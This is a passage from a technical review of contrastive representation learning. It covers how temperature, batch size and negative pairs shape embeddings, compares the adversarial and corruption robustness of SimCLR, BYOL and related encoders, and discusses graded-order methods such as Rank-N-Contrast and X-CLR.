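The exact form of the dissimilar-pair term made little difference for images. On STL-10, the best encoder trained with the two separate losses reached 81.15 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.46 per cent for the best InfoNCE encoder. For sentences, with neighbouring sentences as positive pairs, InfoNCE did better, classifying the sentiment of film reviews with 77.51 per cent accuracy, compared with 73.76 per cent for the two separate losses.

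### Temperature

The temperature changes how the push is divided among the negatives. To derive the division, write $P_{ij}$ for the softmax probability that candidate $j$ is the partner of input $i$, and differentiate the loss $\ell_i = -s_{ii}/\tau + \log\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}$ with respect to each similarity:

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial s_{ii}} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\,(1-P_{ii}), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = \frac{1}{\tau}\,P_{ij} \quad (j\neq i)$$

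Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the similarity to the partner and lowers the similarity to every negative. The probabilities add up to 1, so the pull is exactly as strong as all the pushes together. For two negatives $j$ and $k$, the shared denominator cancels, and the ratio of their pushes is

$$\frac{P_{ij}}{P_{ik}} = e^{(s_{ij}-s_{ik})/\tau}$$

Suppose one negative has a similarity of 0.7 to the input and another has 0.1. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss gives the first $e^{6}$, or about 403, times as much weight as the second. At a temperature of 0.5, it gives the first $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, times as much. A low temperature therefore pushes apart most strongly the inputs whose embeddings are most similar.

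Many of those inputs are false negatives, meaning that they show the same kind of object as the input they are compared with. In CIFAR-10, which has ten equal classes, a tenth of random negatives are false. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the share is only about 0.1 per cent, or 16 of the 16,382 negatives in SimCLR's largest batches. But if those 16 had a similarity of 0.7 to the input and the others 0.1, they would receive 28 per cent of the total push at a temperature of 0.1, and 0.3 per cent at 0.5.

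In *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, Wang and Liu (2020) trained otherwise identical networks at different temperatures and measured three quantities: the accuracy of a linear classifier, how evenly the embeddings are spread (the uniformity loss with its sign reversed), and what they call tolerance, the average cosine similarity between two images of the same class. The last row of the table is for a loss that pushes all negatives away equally hard, which is the high-temperature limit. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

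| Temperature | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Evenness | Tolerance | ImageNet-100 accuracy (%) | Evenness | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 79.75 | 3.86 | 0.04 | 71.53 | 3.92 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 83.27 | 3.60 | 0.18 | 75.10 | 3.69 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 82.69 | 3.17 | 0.33 | 69.03 | 3.32 | 0.43 |
| 1.0 | 82.21 | 2.96 | 0.37 | 63.57 | 3.08 | 0.46 |
| Equal push | 74.83 | 1.68 | 0.61 | 48.09 | 1.74 | 0.53 |

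At a temperature of 0.07, the embeddings cover the sphere almost evenly, and those of two CIFAR-10 images from the same class are on average nearly at right angles. As the temperature rises, embeddings of the same class move closer together, but the embeddings as a whole also concentrate in part of the sphere. Accuracy is highest at intermediate temperatures of 0.2 or 0.3. Wang and Liu call this the uniformity–tolerance dilemma and attribute it to the training objective, which treats every other image as a mismatch regardless of what it shows.

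Pair smoothness followed the same pattern. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the similarity between partners came closer to 1 as the temperature rose. Wang and Liu suggest that a strong push against near neighbours conflicts with pulling partners together, because the nearest negatives often resemble the partner.

Even so, pushing near neighbours away is useful. When Wang and Liu applied the equal push only to the 4,095 nearest negatives, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 74.83 to 84.84 per cent, higher than any InfoNCE encoder in the table. Tolerance in that run was only 0.03, so images of the same class can be far apart on average and still be easy to classify, provided that images of other classes are further away. Average closeness within a class is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of graded order, which needs training on a known quantity such as an angle.

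Because pull and push always balance, changing the temperature also changes the strength of the pull on each similar pair, and the factor $1/\tau$ rescales both. The experiment therefore does not perfectly isolate the push between dissimilar pairs.

### Batch size

Batch size limits which negatives an input is compared with at each step. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning*, analyse an extreme case in which training divides $n$ inputs into fixed batches of $m$ and never reshuffles them. With enough dimensions, the optimum aligns all partners perfectly, and the average similarity of negative pairs is $-1/(n-1)$, the same as when all the inputs form one batch. Every negative pair has this similarity in the single-batch case. The similarities vary with smaller fixed batches because pairs within a batch are further apart and training does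 not control the similarity of individual pairs from different batches.

Four inputs embedded in three dimensions form a regular tetrahedron when they are trained in one batch, with a similarity of −1/3 for every pair. When they are trained in two fixed batches of two, each input sits directly opposite the other input in its batch, with a similarity of −1. The two pairs form two axes, which can be at any angle to each other. The variance of the similarities is 2/9 if the axes are perpendicular and 8/9 if they coincide. When they coincide, inputs from different batches share an embedding even if they have nothing in common. Lee, Lim and colleagues call the extra distance within batches excessive separation.

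Real training reshuffles the batches, which weakens the effect. Even with reshuffling, InfoNCE pushes a given negative away harder in a smaller batch, because the repulsion is divided among fewer negatives. When the team trained SimCLR on CIFAR-100, the variance of negative similarities was 0.1649 with a batch size of 32 and 0.1396 with 512. Adding a penalty on this variance lowered it to 0.1008 and 0.0917, respectively, and improved accuracy most in small batches. Some of the variance reflects real structure, since a dog should be closer to a wolf than to a mug, and the team acknowledges that the penalty can suppress this structure too.

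These values are also far from what an even spread would give. The similarity of two points drawn uniformly from a sphere in $d$ dimensions has a variance of $1/d$, so a variance of 0.14 corresponds to an even spread in only seven dimensions.

### Training without negative pairs

Several methods work well without negative pairs, which suggests that these pairs aren't necessary for a well-organised embedding. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) groups these methods by how they avoid collapse.

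- **BYOL** uses two networks. One takes an augmented copy of an image, and an extra module, the predictor, tries to output the embedding that the other network gives to a second copy. The weights of this other network, the target, are a slow moving average of the first network's weights, and no gradient flows into it.
- **SimSiam** drops the moving average. Both copies go through the same encoder, with a predictor on one side, and training treats the output on the other side as a constant.
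- **DINO** also has a moving-average target, but its outputs are probabilities over a set of learned categories. It subtracts a running average from the target's outputs, so that no category wins for every image, and sharpens them, so that the categories do not all become equally likely.
- **VICReg** pulls partners together, penalises any output coordinate that varies too little across the batch, and penalises correlations between coordinates.

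VICReg removes negative pairs and never compares two different images. But it penalises correlations between coordinates, and, as with the spectral loss, this also discourages the embeddings of random inputs from pointing in the same direction.

BYOL and SimSiam are a more serious problem for the common explanation. BYOL's loss is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the prediction and the target embedding. If the network gives every image the same embedding and the predictor outputs that same vector, the loss is zero, its lowest possible value. The loss does not rule out this collapse, so the training dynamics and the asymmetry between the two branches must prevent it.

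Lee, Arnab and colleagues (2021) ran the best-matched comparison in *Compressive Visual Representations*, training SimCLR and BYOL on ImageNet with the same augmentations, output-layer design and batch size for 1,000 passes through the data. A linear classifier on the frozen network reached 70.7 per cent accuracy for SimCLR and 74.2 per cent for BYOL. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to the test images, accuracy fell to 35.0 per cent for SimCLR and 42.7 per cent for BYOL, or about 50 and 58 per cent of their original accuracy.

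An encoder can learn an embedding that separates classes without negative pairs, and this comparison gives no sign that negative pairs make it more tolerant of corrupted images. The comparison does not show that negative pairs do harm, because BYOL also adds a predictor and a moving average. An encoder may still need some protection against collapse, since all of these methods have it. Where the loss does not provide that protection, the arrangement of the embeddings depends even more on the network and its training.

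### Two opposite claims about input smoothness

Adversarial attacks test worst-case input smoothness. An attacker uses the network's gradients to find a change to the input, too small for people to notice, that makes a classifier fail. Two lines of work reached opposite conclusions about how contrastive training affects vulnerability to these attacks.

Pang, Liu and Zhou (2022), in *RUSH*, argue that contrastive training favours a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how far an attack can move an embedding and so gives the encoder "natural robustness". They reason that contrastive training should reduce the constant because it minimises the distance between the embeddings of similar inputs.

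This argument uses only the pull between similar pairs, so it would apply equally to BYOL, and most strongly to a collapsed encoder, whose Lipschitz constant is zero. Two crops of a photograph can be similar but far apart in pixels, and Pang and colleagues accept that their argument has to measure distance by meaning. A small Lipschitz constant for that distance is pair smoothness, which does not limit how much the embedding changes when an attack alters individual pixels. The pull also lowers an average over sampled pairs, whereas the Lipschitz constant depends on the worst pair among all possible inputs.

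Their experiments confirm the gap. On CIFAR-10, plain SimCLR had 92.6 per cent accuracy on clean images and 0.0 per cent under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. A supervised network, trained on class labels, fell from 87.6 to 0.1 per cent. The robustness appeared only with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common prediction. When the team added noise during classifier training and testing, but not encoder training, accuracy under attack was 67.8 per cent with the contrastive encoder and 37.6 per cent with the supervised one. Adding noise to the positive pairs as well raised the contrastive figure to 77.5 per cent.

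Contrastive encoders may tolerate random noise better than supervised ones, especially after training on noisy pairs. This is expected because training pulls the embeddings of paired inputs together. It also agrees with the theory for natural images, in which noise between paired images reduces the response to faint detail. The encoders may be less robust than measured, because random noise also makes the gradients that guide the attack less reliable.

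Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*. They attacked publicly available ImageNet networks, including some vision transformers. The table covers only the ResNet-50 networks, under an attack that could change each pixel by at most a quarter of one brightness level out of 255, a smaller change than an ordinary image file can record.

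| Training method | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.71 | 28.22 | 63 |
| SimCLR | 68.95 | 10.89 | 84 |
| SwAV | 75.34 | 11.73 | 84 |
| BYOL | 74.56 | 32.61 | 56 |

Gupta and colleagues blame false negatives. Because training pushes apart images of the same class, they argue, each class spreads over a large region of the sphere, many images lie near the boundary with another class, and a small change is enough to move them across it. (Their derivation treats areas on the sphere as if they were distances, so it is a heuristic rather than a proof.)

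They ran a more controlled test of this on CIFAR-10, with the same architecture and training length for every network. One network used supervised contrastive training, which also pushes dissimilar pairs apart but treats all images of a class as positive pairs, so it never pushes those apart. Under AutoAttack, a combination of four strong attacks, its accuracy was 24.3 per cent, compared with 18.6 for ordinary supervised training and 13.7 for SimCLR. A network trained to push dissimilar pairs apart can therefore still be relatively robust. On CIFAR-100, however, the supervised contrastive network did slightly worse than the ordinary supervised one.

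The team also tried removing suspected false negatives, which they identified as negatives whose similarity to the input exceeded a threshold. They lowered this threshold from 0.99 to 0.7 during training. Removing them raised SimCLR's accuracy under the same attack from 13.7 to 19.3 per cent, closing about half the gap to the supervised contrastive network. The gain may not come entirely from weaker repulsion between dissimilar pairs, because the suspected false negatives appear as positives in the formula for the new loss, although the team advises against attracting them in the text.

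On corrupted images, SimCLR's accuracy fell by a third more than the supervised network's, while BYOL did about as well as that network. SimCLR did well with changes in brightness and contrast, which its augmentations include. In these tests, its smoothness depended on which changes the positive pairs contained.

### What a drop in accuracy measures

Suppose an embedding lies at a distance $m$ from the boundary of its class, and the encoder has a Lipschitz constant of $K$. An attack then needs a change of at least

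$$\varepsilon = \frac{m}{K}$$

to alter the classifier's answer. Halving the distance to the boundary lowers this threshold exactly as much as doubling the encoder's sensitivity. A drop in accuracy cannot tell the two apart, and only $K$ concerns input smoothness.

*RUSH* makes a claim about $K$, while Gupta and colleagues propose a mechanism that concerns $m$, so both could be right. To support their mechanism, they report that the average distance between classes was 1.98 times the average distance within a class for supervised contrastive training on CIFAR-10, and only 1.19 times for SimCLR. They did not measure how far the attacks moved the embeddings.

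*Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (Rajput, 2026) shows that an encoder's sensitivity (the size of its matrix of derivatives) and the ratio of distances within classes to distances between them can change independently. Rajput trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with class labels and measured both quantities. Ordinary training gave a sensitivity of 34.58 and a ratio of 1.093. Training on adversarially altered images cut the sensitivity to 2.99 but raised the ratio to 1.353, so the encoder became much smoother while its classes became less distinct. Training that matched the internal features of clean and noisy images gave 8.08 and 0.904. None of these networks used contrastive training, so the results don't show which quantity changes in SimCLR.

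Tests of SimCLR usually discard its last layers and attach a classifier to an earlier one, so they do not directly examine the sphere on which the dissimilar-pair term acts. Çağatan and colleagues compared how far a one-step attack moved the features given to the classifier with how far it moved the classifier's scores. On ImageNet, the scores moved 3.0 times as far as the features for the supervised network, 7.7 times for SimCLR, 12.5 times for BYOL and 17.4 times for SwAV. The ratios depend on the scale of the features, but they show that part of an attack's effect arises after the encoder.

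### Does the push itself raise sensitivity?

Theory suggests that the dissimilar-pair term can make an embedding space less smooth even without false negatives, because an encoder has to magnify the differences between nearby inputs to separate them. *LoCA* proves a gap between a location encoder's loss and the ideal loss, and this gap also holds across a family of encoders whose Lipschitz constants share a limit.

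*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes a similar conflict in supervised networks that classify an input by its distance to learned examples. As the classification loss falls, the network expands the embedding to separate the classes, and its local sensitivity rises. A penalty on sensitivity limits this expansion, and training ends in a compromise between the two. Neither source measures an ordinary contrastive image encoder, so the size of the effect in such encoders remains an open question.

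Lee, Arnab and colleagues added a penalty that should make SimCLR smoother. Their method, C-SimCLR, adds random noise to the embedding and penalises information about one augmented copy that the other copy does not help to predict. With the noise level fixed, the penalty equals a constant minus a multiple of the cosine similarity between the two copies' embeddings, so it adds to the pull between them.

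Lee, Arnab and colleagues connect this penalty to the Lipschitz constant. For any two inputs, the change in the encoder's output divided by the distance between the inputs is a lower bound on the constant, and the penalty reduces this bound at the sampled pairs. They note that this guarantees nothing about other inputs, so the encoder could still be highly non-smooth.

Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose modestly, from 35.0 to 36.8 per cent for SimCLR and from 42.7 to 45.1 per cent for a modified BYOL. In shorter SimCLR runs, noise without the penalty raised accuracy from 32.9 to 35.8 per cent, and the penalty at its best strength added only 0.9 points. At twice that strength, training collapsed, as one would expect if the force pulling embeddings together outweighs the force pushing them apart. The team did not test adversarial attacks.

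### Newer comparisons

The explanation based on false negatives does not easily account for SwAV. SwAV assigns augmented copies of an image to the same cluster and never compares an image with a negative, yet it did almost as badly as SimCLR in the attack by Gupta and colleagues. They argue that SwAV forces the clusters to be equally large, which also spreads the embeddings out. On that account, the spread causes the weakness, whether or not it comes from negative pairs.

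Çağatan and colleagues tested more methods and found that neither version of the explanation holds up. All the networks in the table are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. The average covers attacks tailored to each image and attacks that add the same pattern to every image. MoCo v3 is a contrastive method that combines InfoNCE with a predictor and a moving-average network like BYOL's.

| Method | Negative pairs | Clean accuracy (%) | One-step attack (%) | Average over attacks (%) |
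|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | yes | 74.6 | 42.7 | 40.5 |
| SimCLR | yes | 68.9 | 24.3 | 32.1 |
| BYOL | no | 74.6 | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| VICReg | no | 71.3 | 42.4 | 37.0 |
| DINO | no | 75.3 | 24.7 | 34.2 |
| SwAV | no | 75.3 | 24.7 | 32.6 |
| Supervised | no | 76.1 | 38.8 | 34.5 |

The two contrastive methods are at opposite ends of the range. VICReg, which explicitly requires its outputs to spread out, withstood the attacks well, while DINO, which has no negative pairs, lost 64 per cent of its accuracy under the tailored attacks. Distances within and between classes, measured on CIFAR-10, did not explain the differences in robustness either, which counts against the mechanism Gupta and colleagues propose.

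The results also depend on the kind of attack. On average, SimCLR lost 53 per cent of its accuracy and the supervised network lost 55 per cent, but under the one-step attack SimCLR lost 65 per cent and the supervised network lost 49 per cent. The one-step results closely match those of Gupta and colleagues for the networks that both teams tested, so much of the disagreement comes from the choice of attacks and methods.

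Architecture can reverse the order. As a ResNet-50, MoCo v3 lost 46 per cent of its accuracy and DINO 55 per cent. As vision transformers, MoCo v3 lost 61 per cent and a larger DINO model 42 per cent. Gupta and colleagues had compared these two methods only as transformers, where the method without negatives came out ahead. (Attacks on CLIP, whose pairs and encoders are different again, belong with the measurements of trained models.)

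Çağatan and colleagues also compared three generations of MoCo, all of which use InfoNCE and push negatives apart. The first lost 71 per cent of its accuracy under attack, the second 52 per cent and the third 46 per cent. They attribute the improvement mainly to the extra output layers that the second version added during training, and then to the third version's predictor and larger batches. The public networks also differ in their augmentations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of these changes. Still, the 25-point gap among the MoCo versions is far larger than the 2-point gap between MoCo v3 and BYOL, which does not push negatives apart and lost 48 per cent.

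## Training experiments with a known continuous quantity

When inputs differ in a measurable quantity, such as camera angle, temperature or a person's age, we can check graded order directly by comparing distances between embeddings with differences in that quantity. Classification accuracy doesn't measure graded order.

### Springs and an aeroplane

Hadsell and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind. Their loss treats each pair of inputs separately. Write $D$ for the Euclidean distance between the two embeddings, which need not have length 1, and let $Y$ be 0 for a similar pair and 1 for a dissimilar pair:

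$$L = (1-Y)\,\tfrac12 D^2 + Y\,\tfrac12 \max(0,\ m-D)^2$$

The margin $m$ is the distance beyond which a dissimilar pair no longer adds to the loss.

Hadsell and colleagues compare this to a system of springs. A spring with a rest length of zero joins each similar pair and always pulls. A spring with a rest length of $m$ joins each dissimilar pair, pushing hardest when the two points coincide and not at all once they are $m$ or more apart.

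Suppose A and B are similar, B and C are similar, A and C are dissimilar, and the margin is 1. At equilibrium, the three points lie on a line with B in the middle, 1/3 from each of the others. A and C are then 2/3 apart, so the push between them is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, which balances the pull from B. The total loss is 0.167, compared with 0.5 if all three points coincide. If we make A and B the dissimilar pair instead, C moves to the middle. The springs are equally strong either way, so only the list of similar pairs determines which point lies between the other two.

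Hadsell and colleagues trained a small network with three outputs on photographs of one model aeroplane. The full set of 972 photographs covered 18 directions around the aeroplane, 9 elevations and 6 kinds of lighting. Two photographs formed a similar pair if they came from neighbouring camera positions, whatever the lighting. The 660 training photographs gave 10,989 similar and 206,481 dissimilar pairs. The 312 test photographs formed a cylinder in the output space. The position around the cylinder matched the camera's direction, the height matched its elevation, and lighting had no effect.

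The labels marked both the side view and the view from behind as dissimilar to the front view, without indicating that the view from behind is further from it. The order came from chains of neighbouring views, as it did on the ring of eight positions. The choice of positive pairs followed the camera's movement, so it already contained the continuity.

Locally linear embedding, an older technique that reconstructs each image as a weighted sum of its neighbours, arranged the photographs by lighting even though it received the same correct neighbour pairs.

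### Rank-N-Contrast

Neighbour pairs convey the order only indirectly. *Rank-N-Contrast* (Zha, Cao and colleagues, 2023) puts the full order into the loss. The method is for regression, where a model predicts a number, and it needs a numerical label for every training input.

Take an input $i$, called the anchor, and another input $j$. Let $S_{ij}$ contain $j$ and every other input whose label is at least as far from the anchor's label as $j$'s is. With $M$ other inputs in the batch, the loss for the anchor is

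$$\ell_i = \frac1M\sum_{j\neq i} -\log\frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k\in S_{ij}} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the negative Euclidean distance between the embeddings. This is InfoNCE repeated $M$ times. Each of the other inputs serves once as the positive, and the negatives are the inputs whose labels are at least as far away.

Zha and colleagues illustrate the loss with a batch of four people aged 0, 20, 30 and 70. If the 20-year-old is the anchor and the embeddings lie on a line with one unit of distance for every ten years, then the baby, the 30-year-old and the 70-year-old are 2, 1 and 5 units from the anchor. The table gives the loss at a temperature of 1, first for this layout and then with the baby's and the 70-year-old's distances swapped.

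| Positive | Negatives | Loss, ages in order | Loss, 0 and 70 exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 and 70 | 0.327 | 0.327 |
| 0 | 70 | 0.049 | 3.049 |
| 70 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.125 | 1.125 |

The first row is the ordinary InfoNCE loss with the closest age as the only positive. It is the same for both layouts, so it can't be used to identify the mistaken one. The loss in the second row differs between the layouts because it includes a comparison of the baby with the 70-year-old.

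#### The ordering theorem

If $n$ inputs are equally far from the anchor in age, the loss has no reason to prefer one of them, and each adds at least $\log n$ to the sum. These terms give the loss a lower bound. Zha and colleagues prove that the loss can come as close to this bound as desired, and that the embeddings are "δ-ordered" once it is close enough. For any chosen $\delta$ between 0 and 1, this means the following for every anchor:

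- If one input's label is closer to the anchor's than another's, its scaled similarity $s/\tau$ to the anchor is higher by more than $1/\delta$.
- If two inputs' labels are equally far from the anchor's, their scaled similarities differ by less than $\delta$.

Sorting a batch by embedding distance from any anchor therefore also sorts it by age difference from that anchor. The theorem does not imply that the distances are proportional to the age differences.

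The proof guarantees the order only if the loss is extremely low. For the batches used in the experiments, which have 256 images with two augmented copies each, the loss must be within a millionth of the bound. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether real training produces the order.

The ordering also requires a wide enough range of similarities. On a sphere, the scaled similarity spans at most $2/\tau$. Each additional label distance takes up more than 1 unit of this range, so 100 different label distances fit only if the temperature is below about 0.02. Euclidean distance between vectors of any length has no such limit. When Zha and colleagues used cosine similarity instead, the error in predicting age rose from 6.14 to 6.51 years. They attribute this to cosine similarity ignoring the lengths of the vectors.

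### Order and fragments in trained encoders

One of their tasks was to predict the temperature from 35,417 photographs taken by 44 outdoor webcams. They first trained a network in the ordinary way, by minimising the absolute error of its predictions. In a two-dimensional map of its embeddings, the photographs formed a separate group for each webcam. Supervised contrastive training, which treated each small range of temperatures as a class, also failed to produce a continuous order. With Rank-N-Contrast, the map ordered the photographs by temperature across webcams.

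Maps like these can create or hide gaps. UMAP, which produced the webcam maps, pulls neighbours together and pushes other points apart. In *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020) varied the balance between these forces in t-SNE, a closely related method. On handwritten digits, the standard balance separated the ten digits into clusters, while multiplying the attraction by 30 connected all the clusters. In general, stronger attraction represented continuous structure better, and stronger repulsion represented separate clusters better. The common explanation would suggest the reverse, although these methods position points directly instead of training an encoder.

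Rank correlation is calculated from the original embeddings, so it avoids the problem with maps. Zha and colleagues took 2,000 photographs and compared how similar each pair's embeddings were with how similar their temperatures were. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders agree perfectly, rose from 0.822 with ordinary regression to 0.971 with Rank-N-Contrast. Kendall's rank correlation, a stricter measure, rose from 0.664 to 0.870. The network trained with ordinary regression had therefore learned much of the order, even though it grouped photographs by webcam.

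The next table gives the average prediction errors on three tasks. For the contrastive methods, Zha and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a linear predictor on its embeddings.

| Training | Age (years) | Temperature (°C) | Gaze direction (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 9.59 | 4.70 | 9.43 |
| Supervised contrastive | 8.13 | 3.97 | 9.27 |
| Ordinary regression | 6.63 | 2.95 | 5.97 |
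| Rank-N-Contrast | 6.14 | 2.86 | 5.27 |

All three contrastive methods push dissimilar inputs apart, but they differ in how they use age. SimCLR does not use it, supervised contrastive training uses only whether two people fall in the same age class, and Rank-N-Contrast uses which of two people is closer in age to a third. Contrastive training can thus produce a graded order when its pairs carry graded information, but can leave the embedding fragmented without it.

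A more controlled test supports this. Zha and colleagues removed some of the comparisons from the loss by using only the inputs closest in age to the anchor as positives. The error was 6.46 years with the closest 128 inputs, 6.43 with 256, 6.29 with 384 and 6.14 with all 511. Rank-N-Contrast also beat ordinary regression without augmentation, with an error of 8.96 years compared with 9.53, so augmentation was not the source of its advantage.

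The improved order also helped with ages missing from the training data. In one test on a second collection of faces, the error fell from 18.40 to 15.92 years for the missing ages, but only from 10.82 to 10.46 years for the others.

On the temperature task, accuracy improved much less than order did, and the error fell by only 0.09 °C. Fine-tuning the whole network also removed most of the differences between the older methods. The supervised contrastive encoder then had an error of 6.55 years, slightly better than ordinary regression. Prediction error is therefore only an indirect measure of graded order.

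### Later tests

Chidiac, Six and Worlikar (2024) repeated the age experiment with the original code in *Evaluating Rank-N-Contrast*. Rank-N-Contrast converged faster than ordinary regression, with a final training loss of about 1 compared with 2, but they report the same final validation loss for both methods, about 6.75. When they removed everyone aged 30 to 40 from the training data, both ended at about 8.5, although ordinary regression took much longer. The replication therefore supports the claim of faster learning better than the claim of lower final error. They did not measure the order of the embeddings.

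Chidiac and colleagues also tried to predict the weight of mangoes from 552 photographs, and here ordinary regression converged faster. The encoder's final Rank-N-Contrast loss was 5.37. A collapsed encoder would have a loss of about 5.25 on a batch of 256 images with two copies of each, if every mango had a different weight. If they kept that batch size, their encoder had learned almost no order, probably because it had too few examples.

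In a larger comparison, Lee, Shim and colleagues (2026, *Contrastive Order Learning*) trained the same vision transformer with several losses and predicted each test input's label by averaging the labels of its nearest training embeddings. This tests fairly directly whether neighbours have similar labels. On a video-quality task, the rank correlation between predicted and human scores was 0.614 with supervised contrastive training and 0.812 with Rank-N-Contrast. On age prediction, the difference was small, with errors of 2.625 and 2.531 years respectively.

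On the same video task, RankSim reached 0.814. It is ordinary regression with an added penalty that makes the order of neighbours in the embedding match their order by label. A contrastive loss is therefore not the only way to use graded information.

Lee, Shim and colleagues criticise Rank-N-Contrast for using the order of the labels but not the size of the gaps between them. If the positive is 10 years from the anchor, negatives 11 and 50 years away count equally in the denominator. Their loss attracts every pair with a weight of about $1/d^2$ and repels it with a weight of $d^2$, where $d$ is the difference between the labels. This lowered the age error to 2.461 years. Replacing these weights with ones that depend only on whether two labels are equal raised the error to 2.536, and letting the network learn the weights raised it to 2.880.

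### Graded similarities from captions

Most images have no numerical label, but many have captions. Sobal and colleagues use these to replace the yes-or-no target of InfoNCE with a graded one. Their method, X-Sample Contrastive Loss or X-CLR, runs the captions through an already trained text encoder and turns their cosine similarities $G_{ij}$ into target probabilities:

$$t_{ij} = \frac{e^{G_{ij}/\tau_s}}{\sum_k e^{G_{ik}/\tau_s}}, \qquad \ell_i = -\sum_j t_{ij}\log p_{ij}$$

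Here $p_{ij}$ is the usual softmax probability computed from the image embeddings, and $\tau_s$ is a separate temperature for the captions.

Suppose the three candidates for a dog photograph are another dog, a cat and a mug, with caption similarities of 1, 0.6 and 0.2. At $\tau_s = 0.1$, the value that worked best, the targets are 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003. The other dog still gets nearly all the weight, but the cat gets 55 times as much as the mug.

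Sobal and colleagues trained on ImageNet with captions such as "a photo of a [class name]". They averaged the similarities between images from twelve classes, three each of felines, dogs, balls and musical instruments. The image encoder had learned the four groups, so classes with similar names had similar embeddings. Its classification accuracy was 75.6 per cent, compared with 74.3 for supervised contrastive training and 63.4 for SimCLR.

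A control experiment suggests that the accuracy depends little on whether the similarities are meaningful. When Sobal and colleagues gave each pair of classes a random similarity instead, accuracy was still 74.5 per cent. With similarities based on distance in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, it was 68.3 per cent. Most of the gain over SimCLR thus comes from information about which images share a class. The learned similarities between classes are better evidence of graded order than the accuracy is.

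With real web captions, X-CLR had a smaller advantage over SimCLR. After training on 12 million images, X-CLR reached 59.4 per cent on ImageNet, SimCLR 58.9 and CLIP 58.8.

### Which target distances are possible

A graded target describes an arrangement of points, but that arrangement may not exist. Vock, Duchesnay and Dufumier (2026), in *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning*, work out when it does. They consider losses of the form

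$$L = -\frac1n\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq i} w_{ik}}\,\log\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{s_{ik}}}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of a pair and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of its embeddings, already divided by the temperature. X-CLR sets $w_{ij} = e^{G_{ij}/\tau_s}$. Supervised contrastive training uses 1 for two inputs of the same class and 0 otherwise.

If all weights are positive, the optimum follows as it did for InfoNCE, with the weights in place of the positive-pair ratio:

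$$s_{ij} = \log w_{ij} + c$$

with the same constant $c$ for every pair. The weights therefore prescribe every distance between embeddings, and the question is whether points with those distances exist.

#### Why classes become fragments

Supervised contrastive training has zero weights, so Vock and colleagues analyse it separately. They prove that the optimum places all inputs of a class at a single point if the embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are classes. With $C$ equally large classes, any two of these points have a cosine similarity of $-1/(C-1)$. If we treat 100 ages as classes, any two ages have a similarity of about −0.01, so a 20-year-old is exactly as far from a 21-year-old as from a 70-year-old.

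When classes differ in size, the similarity between two classes depends only on their sizes, and small classes lie closer together. If babies and 90-year-olds are both rare in the data, the ideal encoder places them closer together than two neighbouring ages that are common.

Giving every pair from different classes the same small positive weight still leaves the classes equally far apart, whatever their sizes. A linear formula could still predict the correct age from such an embedding by assigning a number to each point, which is another reason low prediction error doesn't prove graded order.

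#### Straight lines and spheres

Graded weights can also be inconsistent with the shape of the embedding space. *Robust brain age estimation from structural MRI with contrastive learning* (2025) describes a loss called y-Aware, which weights each pair of brain scans by how close the two ages are. In the version that Vock and colleagues analyse, the weight is $e^{-(y_i-y_j)^2}$ for labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, and the embeddings lie on a sphere. With enough inputs, reaching the theoretical minimum would require

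$$\|z_i - z_j\| = \sqrt{2\tau}\;|y_i-y_j|$$

for the unit-length embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$. For ages 20, 30 and 40, the distance from first to last would then equal the sum of the two shorter distances. That is possible only if the three points lie on a straight line, and a straight line meets a sphere in at most two points.

The loss therefore cannot reach that minimum, but the embedding can still preserve the order by placing points along a short arc of the sphere. To recover the distances as well, Vock and colleagues replace cosine similarity with negative squared Euclidean distance. The ideal embedding then reproduces the labels exactly, up to rotation, reflection and shifting, if it has at least as many dimensions as the labels.

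One experiment tested this on handwritten digits, using stroke thickness and slant as labels. After the best-fitting rotation and shift, the learned embeddings accounted for about 96 per cent of the variation in the ideal positions. With thickness alone, the figure was 85 per cent.

X-CLR does not have this problem, because both its targets and its embeddings use cosine similarity. Its ideal solution satisfies

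$$1-\cos(z_i,z_j) = \frac{\tau}{\tau_s}\,(1-G_{ij})$$

if $\tau$ is no larger than $\tau_s$ and the image embeddings have more dimensions than the caption embeddings. The images then copy the arrangement of the captions, on a smaller scale if $\tau$ is below $\tau_s$. Any errors in the text encoder's idea of similarity carry over as well.

This analysis needs an explicit weight for every pair. SimCLR defines similarities only implicitly, through its augmentations, and Vock and colleagues do not determine what arrangement those similarities describe.

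## Measurements of trained models: small changes to an image or a text

Measuring released models shows how smooth the encoders in everyday use are. It cannot isolate the effect of the push, as a training experiment can by changing only one part of the loss, because released models differ in data, architecture and loss all at once. Input smoothness depends on how steeply the embedding changes around an image, but the most detailed recent study measured how quickly that steepness changes.

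### How far the slope at an image holds

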